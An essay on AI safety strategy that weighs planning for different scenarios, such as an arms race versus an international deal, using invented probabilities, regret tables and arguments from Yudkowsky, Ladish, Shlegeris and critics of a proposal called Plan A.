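Doubling the odds of a good outcome helps most when good and bad outcomes are both fairly likely. On Greenblatt's 2025 figures, it removes almost five times as much risk in a race as under a treaty. But if Kokotajlo is right about a race and Lifland is right about Plan A, it removes less risk in a race than under Plan A. Neither comparison accounts for how likely each scenario is.

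Nobody knows whether a given project would double the odds in any scenario, let alone in all of them. People have some evidence about AI timelines and international agreements, but hardly any about how much a particular research team would change the outcome. This makes it easy for them to see high leverage in whichever scenarios suit their own skills.

Writers often plan for the scenario that holds most of the danger, but this overlooks how much of the danger people could remove. In an invented example, short timelines have a 20% chance and a 30% risk of catastrophe, while longer ones have an 80% chance and a 5% risk. Short timelines then account for 6 of the 10 percentage points of total risk. If people could remove a tenth of the risk on short timelines and half of it on longer ones, planning for short timelines would cut total risk by 0.6 points, and planning for longer ones would cut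 it by 2.

### What everyone else is neglecting

Shlegeris argues for paying more attention to bad scenarios because too many plans assume a comfortable one. In *Ten people on the inside*, he claims only that more people should prepare for a careless company than do now, not that most of the field should.

He gives career advice on the same basis. He usually advises safety researchers to stay at a company that has very few of them, although this depends on their skills. He thinks one more person adds much less at Anthropic, where many people would try to put reasonable safeguards in place.

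People can neglect a scenario because it is unpleasant or hard to plan for. One commenter had for several years predicted AGI between 2026 and 2028, while others dismissed the idea and planned for the 2030s. The commenter thought people avoided the early dates because planning for them felt hard.

But extra people may achieve little on a problem that is hard to plan for. Several commenters doubted that ten ordinary safety researchers could do much inside a careless company. By one count, about six people strongly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Another commenter suggested that such departures are evidence about how much insiders can do, since people who leave know more about the company than anyone advising them to stay. This evidence is weak, though, because people leave for many reasons. Shlegeris says most of the leavers he talked to had found the company very unpleasant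 to work at and expected their research to go better elsewhere.

Neglect is therefore a good reason to consider a scenario, but not enough reason to work on it. It also becomes a weaker reason as more people work on the scenario. If fifty researchers respond to Shlegeris by developing cheap safeguards for careless companies, another researcher may do more good working on something else.

### Only the cases people can still win

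In April 2022, Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival so low that, even if doubled, it would still round to 0%. He suggested that people aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant improving the odds as much as possible without pretending that they would probably win. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains that people who think they have no decent chance of success often do nothing, even if some actions would give them a better chance than others, and that Yudkowsky wanted people to avoid this.

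Jeffrey Ladish agreed with the strategy but found the slogan depressing. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he proposed "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by trying to limit the damage, and does better to plan for drawing an "out", a card that could still win the game.

Expected value calculations support this up to a point. If no strategy would do any good in a scenario, that scenario adds zero to every strategy's expected value and can't affect the choice between them. Someone sure that alignment can't succeed in less than ten years could therefore ignore shorter timelines, even very likely ones.

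Yudkowsky warns that people don't stop at one such assumption. Whenever they meet another unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. The table shows an imaginary planner doing this four times. The probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the assumptions above it.

| Assumption | Chance that it holds | Share of possible futures left |
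|---|---|---|
| Alignment turns out to be fairly easy | 40% | 40% |
| The leading company is careful | 40% | 16% |
| Its closest rival is at least a year behind | 25% | 4% |
| No government seizes or sabotages the project | 50% | 2% |

None of these assumptions is absurd, but together they leave the planner preparing for one future in 50. A plan that works only in that future must do 50 times as much good there to match a plan that is equally useful in every future. Yudkowsky says that if betting everything on an improbable assumption were ever justified, people could do it only once. He adds that people who reason this way usually don't count how many times they have done it.

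Humanity may also survive in the futures that a planner's assumption rules out. Suppose that an assumption has a 10% chance of being true, and that humanity's chance of survival is 50% if it is true and 5% if it is false. The probability that the assumption is true and humanity survives is then 5%, and the probability that it is false and humanity survives is 4.5%. A planner who treats survival as impossible when the assumption is false ignores nearly half of humanity's total chance of survival. Yudkowsky expects any survivors to be people who kept an accurate view of their situation and were ready when something unexpectedly went well.

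Ladish doesn't want people to bet on convenient assumptions, but he thinks it is reasonable to start working on something that has to succeed if humanity is to survive, even if the rest of the plan will probably fail. For example, if every good outcome required much better security at AI companies, a security engineer could work on that without assuming that alignment is easy.

It is hard to know which things are necessary. Commenters pointed out that a Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, while people working on AI don't know all the ways things could go well. They might ruin a possibility they hadn't noticed, especially with a drastic plan that makes sense only if nothing else can work. Another commenter imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership and expected many of them to work against each other. Ladish replied that he worried more about people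 not trying to come up with good plans at all.

Multiplying probabilities can also make a good plan look hopeless. Yudkowsky argues in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* that people can make almost anything seem improbable by listing the steps that must all go right and leaving out the alternatives. In the table, the plan seems to fail if a rival is only three months behind. If a treaty could slow that rival, the plan would still work in some of those futures, and its chance would be higher than 2%.

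### What would be good if people did it

Kokotajlo defends *AI 2040* by saying that a good plan is worth recommending even to people who will probably ignore it, rather than by claiming that governments will probably follow it (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*).

An unlikely plan can still be useful. Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A as a minimum standard for other proposals. If a politician wants to weaken safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where that would lead and whether the result would be at least as good as Plan A's. Greenblatt thinks pushing for the plan is worthwhile because even a partial or badly executed version would help. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts it would work as written, but thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development. A detailed plan would also be ready to use if politicians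 suddenly became alarmed about AI.

Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A was that too many unlikely things had to go right for it to work. He then decided this showed how hard the problem was, and that Plan A was still the best available. Tyler John had the same first reaction and still wants more flexible plans, although he is also working on verification technology for Plan A.

Hobbhahn's second thought is a fair defence of the plan's quality, but it doesn't show how many people should work on it. If a hundred people could either raise the chance of Plan A by one percentage point or cut the risk within a race by two, then on Lifland's figures the first option would lower the overall risk by 0.47 points and the second by 0.50. A small change in either assumed effect would reverse the choice, however attractive Plan A is.

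Presenting a recommendation as a story can also mislead people about what is likely. Richard Ngo, who helped the group improve the plan, objected in *Selective Optimism* that readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are there for realism. Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the two. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, made a similar complaint and added that it is not very hard to write a scenario that favours a particular outcome. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* concedes that events will never follow the plan exactly but argues that planning is still useful.

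Publishing a plan like this seems easy to justify, since a small team can write one and thousands of people can use it for comparison. Moving half the field's staff to prepare for it would require much better evidence that they could make the plan happen.

### Plans that help to make themselves true

When some critics object that the United States or China would never agree to Plan A, thezvi jokes, "Not with that attitude", and adds that critics who are right should start looking for an alternative. The joke has a serious point, because whether governments make a deal depends partly on whether they expect one, so a forecast that they won't could help prevent it.

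This can happen under the invented payoffs from the discussion of Tegmark's argument, which were 1 for superintelligence under a government's own control, 0.6 for no superintelligence, 0.2 for superintelligence under its rival's control, and 0 for AI takeover. If the chance of takeover is 50%, a government's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

| Estimated chance that the rival builds | Value of holding back | Value of building |
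|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 33% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Two governments that start with an estimate of 60% will both build, and each will conclude its estimate was right. If they had started at 20%, both would have held back. In this example, advisers who tell each government that a race is unavoidable can cause one.

Optimism about treaties makes a difference only if governments are already fairly worried about takeover. A government that puts the chance of takeover below the 40% threshold from the earlier example will build regardless of what its rival does. A government that puts it at 80% will hold back unless it is more than 83% sure that its rival will build. Convincing governments of the danger therefore makes a deal less vulnerable to pessimistic forecasts.

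Exaggerated fears of falling behind have affected weapons programmes before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that it had very few. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although it also had reasons other than the supposed gap.

Ngo thinks *AI 2040* makes too much of the race between the US and China. Other critics complain that it fails to recognize that the two countries *are* in a race. Larsen replies to Ngo that people, especially in Washington, already talk about AI as a race. thezvi has argued against the race framing for years, but agrees that a scenario in which the two countries trusted each other would seem unrealistic.

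How much a writer should worry that a plan will be self-fulfilling depends on who is listening. A researcher who privately prepares for a race barely changes what Beijing expects, but an official national strategy of winning one might change it a lot. Expectations can also improve quickly. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that until recently AI companies had more or less said they would race. He was encouraged when their employees asked for the ability to slow down and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly supported them. That doesn't show that *AI 2040* changed anyone's mind, and most claims about self-fulfilling plans also lack evidence that the plan caused the change.

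### Preparing for several scenarios

Someone who finds none of these arguments decisive can plan for several scenarios. The forum post on strategy recommends a portfolio of approaches because nobody can predict wars, elections and relations between governments and AI companies well enough to rely on one scenario. Transparency rules would help in many futures, while methods for verifying a pause would be vital in some and useless in others.

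*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* explains how to build such a portfolio. Action X works if condition A holds. Action Y works even if A is false, but needs condition B. If both are false, action Z can still work as long as condition C holds. Suppose that each condition has a 50% chance and that they are independent. A plan that needs all three succeeds 12.5% of the time, while a plan that needs only one of them succeeds 87.5% of the time:

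1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875

The 87.5% figure is too high if the actions all depend on the same unstated condition. A commenter on the post asked what a broad set of actions could achieve if an AI became far more capable than people during a single short training run, with no warning signs. Monitoring, AI-assisted research and emergency regulation might all fail in that case, because each depends on somebody noticing the danger in time. If there were a 70% chance of enough warning, the 87.5% would fall to about 61%. So the most valuable addition to a portfolio may be something that doesn't need a warning, such as a limit on training runs that is already in force.

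The post proposes that governments require AI companies to plan for a list of different futures, including different takeoff speeds. Companies should also say what they will do if a step in their main plan fails. They could do this without giving every scenario equal resources.

A portfolio usually means doing less for the scenario that happens. One way to measure that loss is regret, which is how much less a choice achieves than the best available choice would have achieved in the same scenario. All the numbers in this table are invented, with a 70% chance of a race and a 30% chance of a deal. The last row assumes diminishing returns, so that half the effort produces about 71% of the result.

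| Choice | Good done in a race | Good done under a deal | Largest regret | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only company safety work | 10 | 2 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Only verification | 0 | 12 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Half on each, without diminishing returns | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Half on each, with diminishing returns | 7.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 7.9 |

Doing only company safety work leads to the most regret under a deal, because it achieves 2 when verification would have achieved 12. Doing only verification leads to the most regret in a race, because it achieves nothing when company safety work would have achieved 10.

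Without diminishing returns, splitting the effort halves the largest regret but lowers the expected good from 7.6 to 5.6. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much someone dislikes being badly wrong. Regret also doesn't depend on how likely each scenario is. If a race were 99% likely, splitting the effort would still have the smallest regret of the first three choices, although it would do only about half as much expected good as company work.

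### Why a field can hedge while each person specialises

A whole field usually has diminishing returns, because the first few teams take the most promising projects. With diminishing returns, splitting the effort equally has the highest expected good in the table and the smallest regret. An unequal split would do more good, however. With these numbers, expected good is highest, at 8.4, when the field puts about 82% of its effort into company work and 18% into verification.

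Hedging is harder for one person than for the field, because someone who spends half the week on machine learning and half on arms control may take years to become good at either. Specialising lets them get past the learning stage, and the field is still hedged if other people specialise in other things. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* argues that plans differ so much in how useful they could be that a person's best choice may be a plan that helps only in a minority of futures.

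The right specialism depends on what others have chosen. If everyone in the example already worked on company safety, the next person would do far more good in verification, even though a race was more likely. Once the field had reached the 82–18 split, the next person would do about as much good in either and could choose according to their talents. Individuals can't see how the whole field divides its effort, so funders are often better placed to notice that nobody is preparing for a particular scenario.

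### Choices that close off others

Hedging across scenarios fails if work for one scenario makes another impossible. A company can keep a monitoring team and a treaty team with little conflict, but a government that promises to defeat China can't easily persuade it to accept inspections.

Another invented example shows how much such a conflict might increase the risk of takeover. The risk is 50% in a race and 10% under a deal, and a deal has a 30% chance, so the overall risk is 38%. A public strategy of winning the race lowers the chance of a deal to 20%, which raises the overall risk to 42%. To bring the overall risk back to 38%, the strategy would have to cut the risk within the race from 50% to 45%. A lead would be unlikely to achieve that if nobody used it for safety work.

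Governments can prepare for a race in some ways without giving up on a deal. For example, they can protect model weights while their engineers test verification equipment. Regulating American companies first might even make a deal more likely, as Kokotajlo argues, although China hawks want a commitment from Beijing before they accept any limits at home.

People can also close off options by misleading others about the danger. Yudkowsky considers someone who exaggerates how much hope there is in order to raise money or keep the public calm. If a real opportunity appeared later, that person would need others to believe a very different message and act on it quickly. A campaigner who claims that a treaty is certain to work, or a company that claims its lead makes everyone safe, could have the same difficulty if circumstances change.
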